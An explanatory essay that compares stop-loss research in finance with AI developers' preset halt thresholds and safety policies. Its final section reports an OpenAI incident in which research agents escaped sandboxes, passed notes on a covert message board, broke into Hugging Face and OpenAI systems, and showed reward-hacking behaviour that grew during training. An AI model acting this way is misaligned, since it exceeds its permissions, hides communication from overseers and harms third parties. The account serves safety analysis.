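# What stop-loss research teaches about preset halt thresholds in AI development

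## Stop-loss rules and AI halt thresholds: how each works

Under a stop-loss rule, an investor sells a holding once its losses reach a level chosen in advance. Traders have long used such rules, and finance researchers have studied when they help and when they cost money. Since 2023, several companies that build advanced AI systems have made similar promises. Each company names a level of dangerous ability in a model beyond which it will stop training or releasing models unless certain safeguards are ready. The finance research may therefore offer lessons for AI, but nobody appears to have tested AI thresholds against it directly. Any such lesson is an inference, and its strength depends on how alike the two kinds of rule are.

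### The parts of a stop-loss rule

Suppose an investor buys a share at 100 and does not want to lose much more than 10 on it. The investor tells a broker in advance to sell if the price falls to 90. If it does, the instruction becomes a market order, and the broker sells at once for whatever buyers are offering. That is usually close to 90, though the order does not guarantee it. Stop-loss orders appeal to investors because they can make the decision calmly beforehand instead of while the price is falling.

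Researchers use the term more broadly. *When do stop-loss rules stop losses?* (Kaminski and Lo, 2013) defines stop-loss rules as predetermined policies that reduce a portfolio's exposure after its cumulative losses reach a threshold. Exposure is the amount of money at risk in the investment, so such a policy might sell only half the holding. It might also include instructions for buying back.

Any such rule has five parts: the quantity measured, the threshold, the time window, the action and the restart condition. In the example, the quantity is the share price and the threshold is 90. The threshold can also be written as a return. If P₀ is the purchase price and Pₜ is the price at time t, the rule triggers the first time that Pₜ/P₀ − 1 ≤ −0.10.

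The time window is the period over which the investor measures the loss. Two investors might both describe their rule as a 10% stop but measure the loss over different periods. If a share bought at 100 loses 1 every month, an investor who measures from the day of purchase sells after ten months, while one who sells only after a 10% fall within a single month still holds it. The starting point also matters. If the share instead climbs from 100 to 130 and slips back to 115, the first investor is 15 ahead and keeps the share, but someone who measures from the highest price so far has already sold, because a 10% fall from 130 triggers a sale at 117.

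The action covers what the investor sells and the safe asset the money moves into, typically cash or short-term government debt. The restart condition determines when the investor buys back in, such as when the price recovers to 95 or after twenty trading days. A plain sell order at 90 has no restart condition, so once the broker has sold, the investor stays out until he or she decides to buy again.

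### If-then commitments

The AI counterpart is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to halt work if a model shows a specified capability and specified safeguards are not in place. The halt threshold is the measured level at which the developer has said in advance it will stop training, release or internal use.

Much of the form of AI halt thresholds goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an outline for developers published in September 2023 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Under this outline, a good policy has five components. Limits are the observations that would show it is unsafe to keep scaling up. Protections are the measures that contain the risk. Evaluation is the procedure for catching early warning signs, and response is the developer's readiness to pause until protections improve. Accountability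 covers how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word.

Most of this corresponds to parts of a stop rule. Limits set the quantity and the threshold, evaluation sets the timing, and response sets the action and the restart condition. Protections have no counterpart, because a sell order at 90 triggers whenever the price reaches 90, however well the investor has prepared. An AI halt takes effect only if the capability has reached its threshold and the matching safeguards are missing, so a developer that builds its safeguards early enough never has to stop. In one of METR's examples, a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Before building it, the developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Before deploying it, the developer would also need monitoring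 and restrictions on use. For abilities that could lead to human extinction, METR suggested that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause.

METR expected the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would halt where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue elsewhere. This argument depends heavily on the evaluations being accurate enough, and METR itself doubted that anyone could yet build tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

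Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, set out the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if it needs time to install them. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a "tripwire". In the primer's main example, it is the ability to coach a would-be attacker through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky assumes an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may keep it only if theft is highly unlikely.

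Testing this tripwire directly would mean recruiting such people and seeing whether they built the weapon, which is out of the question. Testers mostly use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those probably could not coach an attacker, but testers learn much less from a good result. Karnofsky therefore describes a buffer between the level that triggers a halt and the level that the model must not reach.

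Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, specified the size of the buffer. As quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. The tests would be set to trigger about sixfold short of the dangerous level. If a model fell just under the trigger at one test, it should still be short of the dangerous level after the next fourfold increase, by a factor of 1.5, while the testers finish their work. This works only if the testers know where "sixfold short" lies. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024.

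The three best-known policies now differ considerably. Anthropic's original policy, as summarised in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next danger level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, its promises to delay work have depended on what competitors do. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and lists capability thresholds beside two sets of safeguards, those Anthropic plans to adopt itself and the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry.

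Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated its model Astra as the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI plans to extend the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also disclosed temporary pauses in training.

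Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and has revised it since. The first version, as described in the Carnegie Endowment primer, defined "Critical Capability Levels" and planned early-warning tests with thresholds set below those levels as a buffer. If a model reached a test threshold before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option weakens the rule considerably. A stop-loss rule with a similar option would let an investor respond to a price of 90 by checking the price more carefully instead of selling.

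### One commitment in five parts

Anthropic's current policy contains a commitment for the case in which the company is ahead of its rivals. It applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor is close to one. Set beside the sell order, its parts look like this:

| Part | Sell order at 90 | Commitment for when Anthropic leads |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share price | How far models can automate AI research, and how close competitors are |
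| Threshold | 90 | Models able to replace all the company's research staff, or a doubled pace of AI progress, plus "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model |
| Time window | From the day of purchase | "Imminently" for Anthropic's model, "soon" for a competitor's |
| Action | Sell the whole holding | Require a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment "as needed" |
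| Restart condition | None | The argument succeeds, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |

The capability threshold is the most exact entry. Anthropic counts its research staff as replaceable if models could do all their work at no more than five times the cost. It defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of normal progress in one year, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by eighty-one. The doubling must plausibly come from automated research, and it counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. Even so, the company amended the definition in April and July 2026, and concedes in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

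The entries that decide whether work stops are the vaguer ones. Anthropic does not say how large a lead must be to count as significant, or what would count as clear evidence about a competitor's unreleased models. A delay "as needed" might mean holding back one release for a week or ending all training. The commitment has no testing schedule of its own. The nearest equivalent is a separate promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate, whereas an investor using a stop-loss does not set the share price that triggers it.

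The restart condition is also odd. A developer can end the halt by showing that the risk is contained, but the halt can also end because a competitor catches up, which may leave the danger unchanged.

Anthropic kept the wording loose because it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies, and because it has found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for a technology that changes this fast. What happened to the sixfold buffer partly supports that. The company also remains free to pause in cases the commitment does not cover. As of 30 November 2026, it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the freedom to pause differs from a stop rule, which is meant to take the decision away from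 whoever would otherwise have to make it under pressure.

### Limits of the comparison

When a stop-loss order at 90 fires, an investor who bought at 100 has already lost 10. The loss that triggers the sale is the harm the rule is meant to limit, so the trigger always reflects real harm. AI developers instead measure what a model can do and infer what harm might follow. They can therefore halt before anyone is harmed, which a stop-loss doesn't allow, but the test may misjudge the capability, or the capability may never lead to harm. OpenAI tries to limit both problems. Under its framework, it tracks a capability most closely only if it can identify a causal route to severe harm and build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.

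Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer recommends acting early through if-then commitments mainly for a small number of discrete catastrophes, and warns that they may fit badly where harm builds up through many smaller incidents. A stop-loss, by contrast, triggers when accumulated losses reach a preset level.

The two rules also depend on different kinds of measurement. A heavily traded share has a new price every few seconds while the exchange is open, and checking it takes almost no effort. Capability tests take days or weeks, the developer usually runs them itself, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it after better prompting, further training or access to more tools. Anthropic found in its first-year review that it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to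 six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Developers therefore have to choose between testing more often and testing more carefully, whereas investors can check a price as often as they like without making the reading less accurate.

Investors can see from a price feed whether a share has touched 90, but it is not always clear when an AI model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It did not decide that the model met the threshold until 1 September. In February, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

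An investor who loses 10% needs a gain of about 11% to recover, and markets often provide one, but recovery from some AI harms would be impossible. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for risks whose harms are immediate or cannot be remedied, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An investor can sensibly judge a stop-loss by its average result, since gains in good years offset losses in bad ones. Averages are a poorer guide when a single failure could be permanent, so a halt threshold might be worth having even if most of the halts it caused turned out to be unnecessary. How many unnecessary halts are tolerable depends on their consequences, since delay can also do lasting damage if it holds back a medical advance or lets a less careful developer take the lead.

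Finally, there is much more evidence on stop-loss rules than on AI halt thresholds. Kaminski and Lo tested their rules on daily prices of index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock market index. Twenty years of daily prices provide roughly 5,000 observations, on which a researcher can test any number of rules. The first AI policies with halt thresholds date only from late 2023, and Astra is OpenAI's first case at the Critical level. Market data also show what would have happened without the sale, which more years of AI experience would not. After an investor sells at 90, the share goes on trading, so anyone can look up what holding on would have earned. If a developer halts work on a model and no disaster follows, there is no such record of whether continuing would have led to one.

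## When a stop-loss adds value: the Kaminski and Lo result

Kaminski and Lo judge a stop-loss by its stopping premium, which is the investor's expected return with the rule minus the expected return without it. They found that whether the premium is positive depends largely on how returns change over time. A stop-loss lowers the expected return if past losses carry no information about future returns, and it can raise it if losses tend to be followed by further losses.

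### The stopping premium

Kaminski and Lo's rule has three settings: a loss threshold, a re-entry threshold and a window. If the market's returns over the window add up to a loss greater than the loss threshold, the investor moves everything into a safe asset. The investor moves it all back once the market's return in a single period reaches the re-entry threshold.

Suppose the window is three months, the loss threshold is 10%, the re-entry threshold is 2%, and the safe asset pays 0.1% a month. The market returns −4%, −5% and −3%, a total of −12%, so the investor spends the fourth month in the safe asset. The market returns −1% that month, below the re-entry threshold, so the investor stays out for the fifth month too. The market gains 3% in the fifth month, so the investor goes back in at the start of the sixth. Over the two months out, the market gains 2% and the investor earns 0.2%, so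 the stop costs 1.8 percentage points.

The 12% lost before the sale does not count, because the investor bears that loss with or without the rule. The two strategies differ only while the investor is out of the market, which leads to a simple formula:

Stopping premium = p × (safe return − expected market return while stopped out)

Here p is the probability of being stopped out, or the long-run share of time the investor spends in the safe asset. The two strategies earn the same return while the investor is in the market, so they differ only while the investor is out, by the safe return minus the market return. The stopping premium is the average difference over all periods, so it equals p times the average difference while stopped out. If an investor is out 20% of the time, the safe asset pays 4% a year, and the market returns 1% a year during those spells, the stopping premium is 0.2 ×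 (4 − 1) = 0.6 percentage points a year.

Kaminski and Lo assume that the market beats the safe asset on average. Otherwise, any rule that took the investor out of the market would appear to add value, even one that triggered at random.

They also divide the premium by p to get the stopping ratio, the average gain per period spent out of the market. To show why it is useful, they compare a policy that has a premium of 1% and keeps the investor out 25% of the time with one that has a premium of 2% and keeps the investor out 10% of the time. Kaminski and Lo conclude that the 1% policy is better on a total-return basis, but by their formula its stopping ratio is 1% ÷ 0.25 = 4%, while the 2% policy's is 2% ÷ 0.10 = 20%, so the 2% policy is better on both measures. The mistake seems to come from treating 1/p as the length of a typical stop. p doesn't determine that length, since an investor who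 is out 10% of the time might be out for one month in every ten or for ten straight months in every hundred.

### Returns without a pattern

In a random walk, each period's return is independent of all the earlier ones. A 10% loss then reveals nothing about next month, and the market's expected return while the investor is stopped out is the same as at any other time. The formula becomes:

Stopping premium = −p × risk premium

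The risk premium is the market's average return minus the safe return. Since it is positive and p cannot be negative, the stopping premium is never above zero. Changing the thresholds or the window changes only p, so the best stop under a random walk is one that never triggers. By the same logic, a halt threshold based on a test with no predictive value would have the drawbacks of halting and no benefits.

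In Kaminski and Lo's data, futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, returned an average of 7.3% a year between January 1993 and November 2011, and futures on ten-year US Treasury notes returned 1.2%. With the notes as the safe asset, the risk premium is 6.1 percentage points. If stock returns were a random walk, an investor who was out of stocks 10% of the time would give up about 0.6 points a year.

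In exchange, the investor's returns would vary less. The S&P futures had a volatility (the standard deviation of their returns) of 19.5% a year. If the safe asset were riskless, spending a tenth of the time out of the market would cut that to about 18.5%. But the investor could do better by permanently keeping a tenth of the money in the safe asset, which would lower returns by the same 0.6 points and cut volatility to about 17.5%.

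Kaminski and Lo suspect that this result explains why academics paid so little attention to stop-loss rules. In the 1960s and 1970s, many economists regarded the random walk as a consequence of efficient markets, and tests of similar trading rules found no excess profits. In 1988, Lo and MacKinlay published evidence against the random walk, using weekly returns on US stock indexes from 1962 to 1985. Others have since found similar departures from it elsewhere.

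### Momentum and mean reversion

The simplest alternative to a random walk is a market in which each return depends partly on the previous one:

Expected return next period = average return + ρ × (latest return − average return)

ρ (rho) is the serial correlation, the correlation between one period's return and the next period's. If ρ is 0.2 and the market has just returned 5 points less than its average, its expected return next period is 1 point below average. When ρ is positive, returns have momentum and bad results tend to be followed by more bad results, whereas a negative ρ means that returns are mean-reverting and bad results tend to be followed by a recovery.

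According to Kaminski and Lo, a stop adds value under momentum if:

ρ ≥ Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to risk, is the risk premium divided by the volatility. The condition weighs the risk premium lost in each period out of the market against the benefit of avoiding below-average returns. Suppose the return that triggered the sale was one standard deviation (σ) below average. Momentum carries a fraction ρ of that shortfall into the next period, so the market's expected return is ρσ below its average, and the investor avoids that shortfall by being out. The stop breaks even if ρσ equals the risk premium, or equivalently, if ρ equals the Sharpe ratio.

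The serial correlation and the Sharpe ratio must be measured over the same length of time. A fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.00 has a monthly ratio of about 0.29 (1 ÷ √12) and a daily ratio of about 0.06. A serial correlation of 0.1 would therefore exceed the Sharpe ratio if measured on daily returns, but would be well below it if measured on monthly returns. The conversion is approximate because dividing by the square root assumes that returns are independent.

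The condition rests on several other approximations. Kaminski and Lo assume a window so long that the newest return is practically unrelated to the one that has just dropped out. In their proof, the investor buys back in after one period, whatever the market does. They put the effect of other settings into a remainder term, which they say helps the stop for "reasonable" parameters, but they don't specify those parameters. They also assume that the return that triggers the sale is at least one standard deviation below average. For normally distributed returns and a long window, the gap is closer to 0.9 standard deviations, which would raise the hurdle by about a tenth. They leave out trading costs as well.

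The condition still held up well when Jeon and Masturzo (2025), of the investment firm Research Affiliates, simulated it in *Stop the Losses!* They generated 900 artificial return histories of 25 years each, all with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.025 but with serial correlations ranging from −0.075 to 0.125. With a 5% stop and a more realistic re-entry rule, the stop made almost no difference on average when the serial correlation equaled the Sharpe ratio of 0.025. Results improved steadily as the correlation rose above that level and worsened steadily as it fell below.

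The S&P futures do not meet the condition on a daily scale. Their Sharpe ratio relative to Treasury notes was about 0.31 a year, or 0.02 a day, while Kaminski and Lo list the futures' daily serial correlation as −0.06 (they call it positive in the text, which seems to be a mistake). Estimates of the correlation over rolling periods of 75 and 150 days alternated between positive and negative, so a daily stop would have suited some years better than others.

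A stop-loss performs worse under mean reversion than under a random walk because the investor misses the rebound as well as the risk premium. In the S&P data, a daily correlation of −0.06 implies an expected rebound of about 0.07% on the day after a fall of one standard deviation. The risk premium is only about 0.02% a day, so on the first day out of the market, the missed rebound costs roughly three times as much as the missed premium.

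Carr and López de Prado (2014), in *Determining Optimal Trading Rules Without Backtesting*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In their simulations, the price itself drifts back towards a target. They combined 21 stop levels with 21 profit targets and ran 100,000 simulated price paths through each combination. In one set of runs, the trade had no expected profit and prices reverted quickly, closing half of any gap within five periods. The best policy in those runs was to take small profits and tolerate large losses, and the worst was to pair a tight stop with a distant profit target. As the reversion slowed and the price came to resemble a random walk, the differences faded until no combination stood out. An investor who then chose the stop level that had worked best in the past would be fitting the rule to noise.

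### Good and bad states

Many investors use stops because they fear an abrupt change in the market, such as the crash of October 1987 or the turmoil of August 1998. Kaminski and Lo represent such changes with a regime-switching model. The market is in either a good state or a bad one, each with its own average return and volatility, and has a fixed chance of switching in every period. Returns are independent within each state, so a stop cannot profit from momentum there. It helps only if it tends to get the investor out of the market during the bad state.

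What matters is therefore the stop's accuracy, q, which is the share of stopped-out time that falls in the bad state. While the investor is out in the bad state, the gain is the safe return minus the bad return. While the investor is out in the good state, the cost is the good return minus the safe return. Together these give the stopping ratio:

Stopping ratio = q × (safe return − bad return) − (1 − q) × (good return − safe return)

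The ratio is zero or better if:

q ≥ (good return − safe return) ÷ (good return − bad return)

For S&P futures, Kaminski and Lo estimate average returns of 22.3% a year in the good state and −39.0% in the bad one. With a safe return of 1.2%, being out of the market gains 40.2 points a year in the bad state and loses 21.1 in the good one. The required accuracy is therefore 21.1 ÷ 61.3, or about 34%, so the stop can be wrong almost two-thirds of the time and still break even. At 50% accuracy, the stopping ratio would be about 9.5 points, and an investor who was out 10% of the time would gain almost a point a year.

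For the good and bad states to average out at 7.3%, the market must have spent roughly a quarter of the period in the bad state, so a stop that fired at random would be right about 25% of the time. The rule needs to beat that by only about ten percentage points. But that margin is based on estimates from the whole 1993–2011 period, which an investor in 1995 could not have known.

The required accuracy depends heavily on the return in the bad state. In the table below, the good return stays at 22.3% and the safe return at 1.2%.

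| Return in the bad state | Required accuracy |
|---|---|
| −80% | 21% |
| −39% | 34% |
| −20% | 50% |
| 0% | 95% |
| +3% | 109% (impossible) |

In the last row, the safe asset returns less than the stock market even in the bad state. An investor who sells gives up 21.1 points a year in the good state and 1.8 points a year in the bad one. Even a perfectly accurate stop, which triggered only in the bad state, would lose the 1.8 points, so a better signal cannot make the stop add value.

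Kaminski and Lo suggest that stops may be popular partly because an investor who is very pessimistic about the bad state can justify even a stop with low accuracy. But that justification depends on the pessimism being warranted. If the true return in the bad state were −20% rather than −39%, a stop with 40% accuracy would lose money.

The safe asset's return may also differ between the states. If the Treasury notes still paid 1.2% in the good state but lost 10% a year in the bad one, the investor would gain only 29 points by being out in the bad state. The required accuracy would then rise from 34% to 42%.

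This calculation is just arithmetic, so it would also hold for AI halt thresholds, provided that someone could put values on the outcomes. The 34% would not carry over, since it comes from the S&P. A developer would need to estimate how good it is to continue when a model is safe, how bad it is to continue when the model is dangerous, and how good or bad halting is in each case. The more severe the danger, the less accurate the test has to be, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the estimate of severity, and there is no price history to base that estimate on. The last row of the table also has an AI counterpart. If halting leaves the world no safer than continuing, for instance because a rival releases the same capability anyway, no test is accurate enough to make the halt worthwhile.

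### The futures test

Kaminski and Lo tested their rule on the 1993–2011 futures prices, with an investor who moved from the S&P into Treasury notes after losses. They tried daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly versions with windows of three, five and ten periods, so the windows ranged from three trading days to 600. Their charts also cover longer versions. They set the loss threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the re-entry threshold between 0.5 standard deviations below the mean and 1 above it. They reported results across the whole range to avoid picking out settings that happened to do well.

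Over short windows, the stopping premium was negative for most settings, but it could be positive in versions that worked at monthly or longer intervals. In one monthly version, the stop raised the return by 1.5% and lowered volatility by 5%. Kaminski and Lo took this as a sign that US stocks show momentum after sustained losses, even though their daily returns do not. The loss threshold affected the results more than the re-entry threshold did.

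The evidence for the long windows is thinner than the amount of data suggests, because the period's 4,700 or so trading days contain fewer than eight separate 600-day windows. The period also includes two of the longest falls in modern US stock prices, in 2000–2002 and 2007–2009, and a slow stop should do best during long falls. A few episodes may therefore account for much of the gain.

Some of the gain may also have come from the Treasury notes. Their returns had a correlation of −17% with the S&P's, so they tended to rise when stocks fell. Kaminski and Lo also found signs of momentum in long-term bonds after long spells of stock losses, which they link to a "flight to safety", in which frightened investors sell shares and buy government debt. An investor who sold stocks during such a spell moved into an asset that others were bidding up. A halted AI developer has no obvious reason to expect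 its own position to improve as the danger grows.

### Average returns and worst losses

The stopping premium is an average, and many investors would accept a lower average return to avoid a disaster. In Jeon and Masturzo's simulations, described above, stops made returns less skewed towards large losses at every level of serial correlation, even where they reduced the average.

Jeon and Masturzo then tested stops on 25 years of market data, using a set of 12 strategies that buy some futures and currencies and sell others short to collect small, steady gains. (Selling short means selling something borrowed in the hope of buying it back for less.) After trading costs, none of the stop settings raised the overall return or the Sharpe ratio. This did not surprise them, because such strategies make money on average and an investor gives up that income while out of the market. But every setting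 reduced the skew towards large losses, and the moderate ones also reduced the largest fall from a previous peak with little loss of return.

In a separate test on a trend-following strategy, stops would have added value when markets collapsed in March 2020. But they would have only roughly broken even in April 2025, when US tariff announcements caused a sharp fall, because the investor would have missed much of the rebound.

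The most dramatic results come from *Taming Momentum Crashes* (Han, Zhou and Zhu, 2014), which studied a popular strategy that buys shares with strong recent returns and sells short those with weak ones. The strategy earned an average of 0.99% a month between 1926 and 2013, but occasionally lost heavily when the weak shares rebounded. It lost 49.79% in its worst month and about 70% over July and August 1932.

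Han and colleagues put a separate stop on every share. At the start of each month, the investor buys the tenth of shares with the highest returns over an earlier six-month period and sells short the tenth with the lowest. During the month, the investor sells any share in the first group that falls 10% and buys back any share in the second group that rises 10%, which ends the bet against it. The investor then keeps the money in short-term government debt until the end of the month.

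With these stops, the average return rose to 1.69% a month and the worst monthly loss shrank to 11.36%. In the month when the original strategy lost 49.79%, the version with stops gained 1.69%, because the shares that had not hit their stops did well. On average, the investor closed slightly under a third of the positions each month. Part of the improvement is an artefact, because Han and colleagues had no opening prices for 1962 to 1992 and assumed that every sale in those years took place exactly at the stop. With those years left out, the average return still rose from 0.89% to 1.45% a month.

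This fits the idea that stop-losses work when bad results lead to worse ones, but it does not directly test Kaminski and Lo's condition, which concerns the returns of a whole portfolio over time. Han and colleagues instead removed individual shares and kept the rest.

Han and colleagues also suggest why prices might keep moving after a stop triggers. In their model, some traders use stops, and the prospect of their forced sales lowers the price. The effect grows as the price nears the stop and is larger for more volatile shares. In line with this, the stop added 0.72 points a month among the most volatile fifth of shares but only 0.15 among the least volatile. If this explanation is right, part of the momentum that makes stops profitable comes from other people's stops, and there is no reason to expect the same mechanism in AI.

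The main objection to these results is that they leave out trading costs. Han and colleagues reply that stops increase trading by about 40% but returns by about 70%, so the strategy should still earn more after costs. LeCompte, in *Stop-losses to Avoid Stock Momentum Crashes?*, agrees that the extra costs are probably smaller than the extra returns. But he warns that a share that has just hit its stop may be unusually expensive to trade, and that some of the weak shares, which produce most of the improvement, may be costly or impossible to sell short. He also suggests that the researchers' choices of threshold and rule may have happened to suit a handful of crashes. LeCompte was reviewing a 2016 revision of the study, which used a more complicated rule and reported a still higher return of 1.93% a month.

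Alpha Architect (2016), an investment firm, looked at the strategy without the short sales. In the original results, the 10% stop barely changed the average return on the strong shares, from 1.24% to 1.27% a month, and a 15% stop reduced it slightly. The firm then ran its own test on larger US companies from 1927 to 2013, buying only the strong shares. Even before costs, the portfolio without a stop had a higher return and Sharpe ratio than the versions with 5% and 10% stops, although those versions had smaller falls from their peaks. Alpha Architect suggests subtracting another 3 to 6 percentage points for trading costs, which might eliminate the benefit.

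The 2014 study reported a gain of 0.70 points a month, or about 8.4 points a year. Costs of 3 to 6 points would take a large share of that, though not necessarily all, but an investor who bought only large companies would have had no gain in average return even before costs. The reduction in the worst losses is much better supported, as it appears in both tests and in Jeon and Masturzo's work on other assets.

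### A well-kept stop on a losing strategy

Even a stop that limits losses exactly as intended cannot make up for a strategy that loses too often. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, give an example from four AI trading agents built by their company, Hygentra. The agents traded mainly cryptocurrencies between February and August 2026 and closed 2,627 positions, about 18% with real orders and the rest simulated at live prices.

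Each agent declared a stop when it opened a position, and 97.5% of the total amount lost on losing trades fell within the declared limits. The busiest agent, Agent-1, still lost an average of 0.043% per trade. When Naja and colleagues recalculated its results as if every losing trade had closed no worse than its stop, the average loss fell by almost half, to 0.023%, so the agent would still have lost money with perfect execution.

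Agent-1 lost money because it won too few of its trades. Its average winning trade gained 1.14% and its average losing trade lost 0.92%, so it needed to win 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 1.14), or just under 45%, of its trades to break even, but it won 42.5%. Its typical loss was already the smallest of the four agents', and the most profitable agent had the largest typical loss.

An AI developer could likewise keep every promise to halt at a threshold that does little good. Outsiders can check whether it halted when it said it would, but they would need other evidence to judge whether halting there was wise.

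The study is weak evidence about trading in general. The company was assessing its own product over six and a half months, and a configuration change disabled the stops for almost two weeks in August. Agent-1's shortfall could also be bad luck, since the margin of error on its win rate includes the break-even level. The recalculation compares imperfect stops with perfect ones, so it doesn't show whether Agent-1 would have done better with no stop.

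## Does a warning sign in AI development predict worse to come?

Kaminski and Lo's result implies that a stop-loss can raise returns only if a loss helps predict the returns that follow it. The similar question for AI is whether trouble with a model makes further trouble more likely. The answer seems to depend on the kind of trouble. Misbehaviour grew worse during one OpenAI training run, and OpenAI has since found ways to reduce it. There is fairly good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but much less evidence about how dangerous that is.

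### What plays the part of a return

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of an investor's return is the net benefit of continuing:

Net benefit of continuing = benefit − (probability of harm × size of harm)

The benefit includes revenue, research results and the finished model's value to its users. The harm has to include losses to outsiders, which a developer would miss if it looked only at its own accounts.

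Suppose a month of continuing is normally worth 10 units more than a month of halting. If a warning sign means that next month's net benefit will probably be 4 units lower than usual, continuing is still better by 6. If the expected drop is 15 units, halting is better by 5. A warning sign therefore justifies halting only if the incidents it predicts are bad enough to outweigh what the developer gives up by stopping. Similarly, momentum in a market has to exceed the Sharpe ratio before a stop-loss rule improves returns.

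The danger from AI development can't be looked up like a share price. Outsiders see only warning signs, such as incidents and test results, and a sign can matter even if it did little harm itself. Amodei (2026) makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about OpenAI's July incident, in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he argues that more capable agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. His forecast is about the size of the harm, so it could come true even if agents misbehaved no more often than before.

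### Incidents that grew worse

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a dated account of the events that began in May and ended with the July incident. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer to complete a task. Many ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

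On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in software that the sandboxes shared. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. Agents gained administrator access to the shared software on 26 June, and by 4 July their activity had knocked it out of service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the software by 8 July.

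OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. On 8 July, the day the rebuild finished, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. Between 10 and 12 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following week, they gained access to OpenAI's own research systems. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate.

This looks like momentum, since the breaches became more serious over time and the first repair did not end them. One breach could also plausibly lead to another in two ways. First, the agents shared their discoveries on the message board, so later agents could build on them. Second, training could make cheating more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, using monitors that read the model's written reasoning. The rates of elaborate cheating and unauthorised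 communication both rose during the run. Training had reinforced the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to use similar tricks later. If a model earns rewards by cheating, training will tend to make cheating more common until someone notices and changes the rewards.

One of OpenAI's teams saw both the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these events were. A rule that halted the work at the first unauthorised internet access would have triggered more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But that rule is chosen with hindsight, and it might have caused many halts over harmless events in other training runs.

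It is less clear whether the worsening continued after July. OpenAI's running page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, has sections for July, August and September, so incidents continued to come to light. But the company describes the July intrusion as still the most severe case it has identified.

### Faults that developers corrected

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it while working on the same cybersecurity tasks. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

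The investigation also found a specific cause. The agents seem to have turned to other people's systems largely because they would not give up on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

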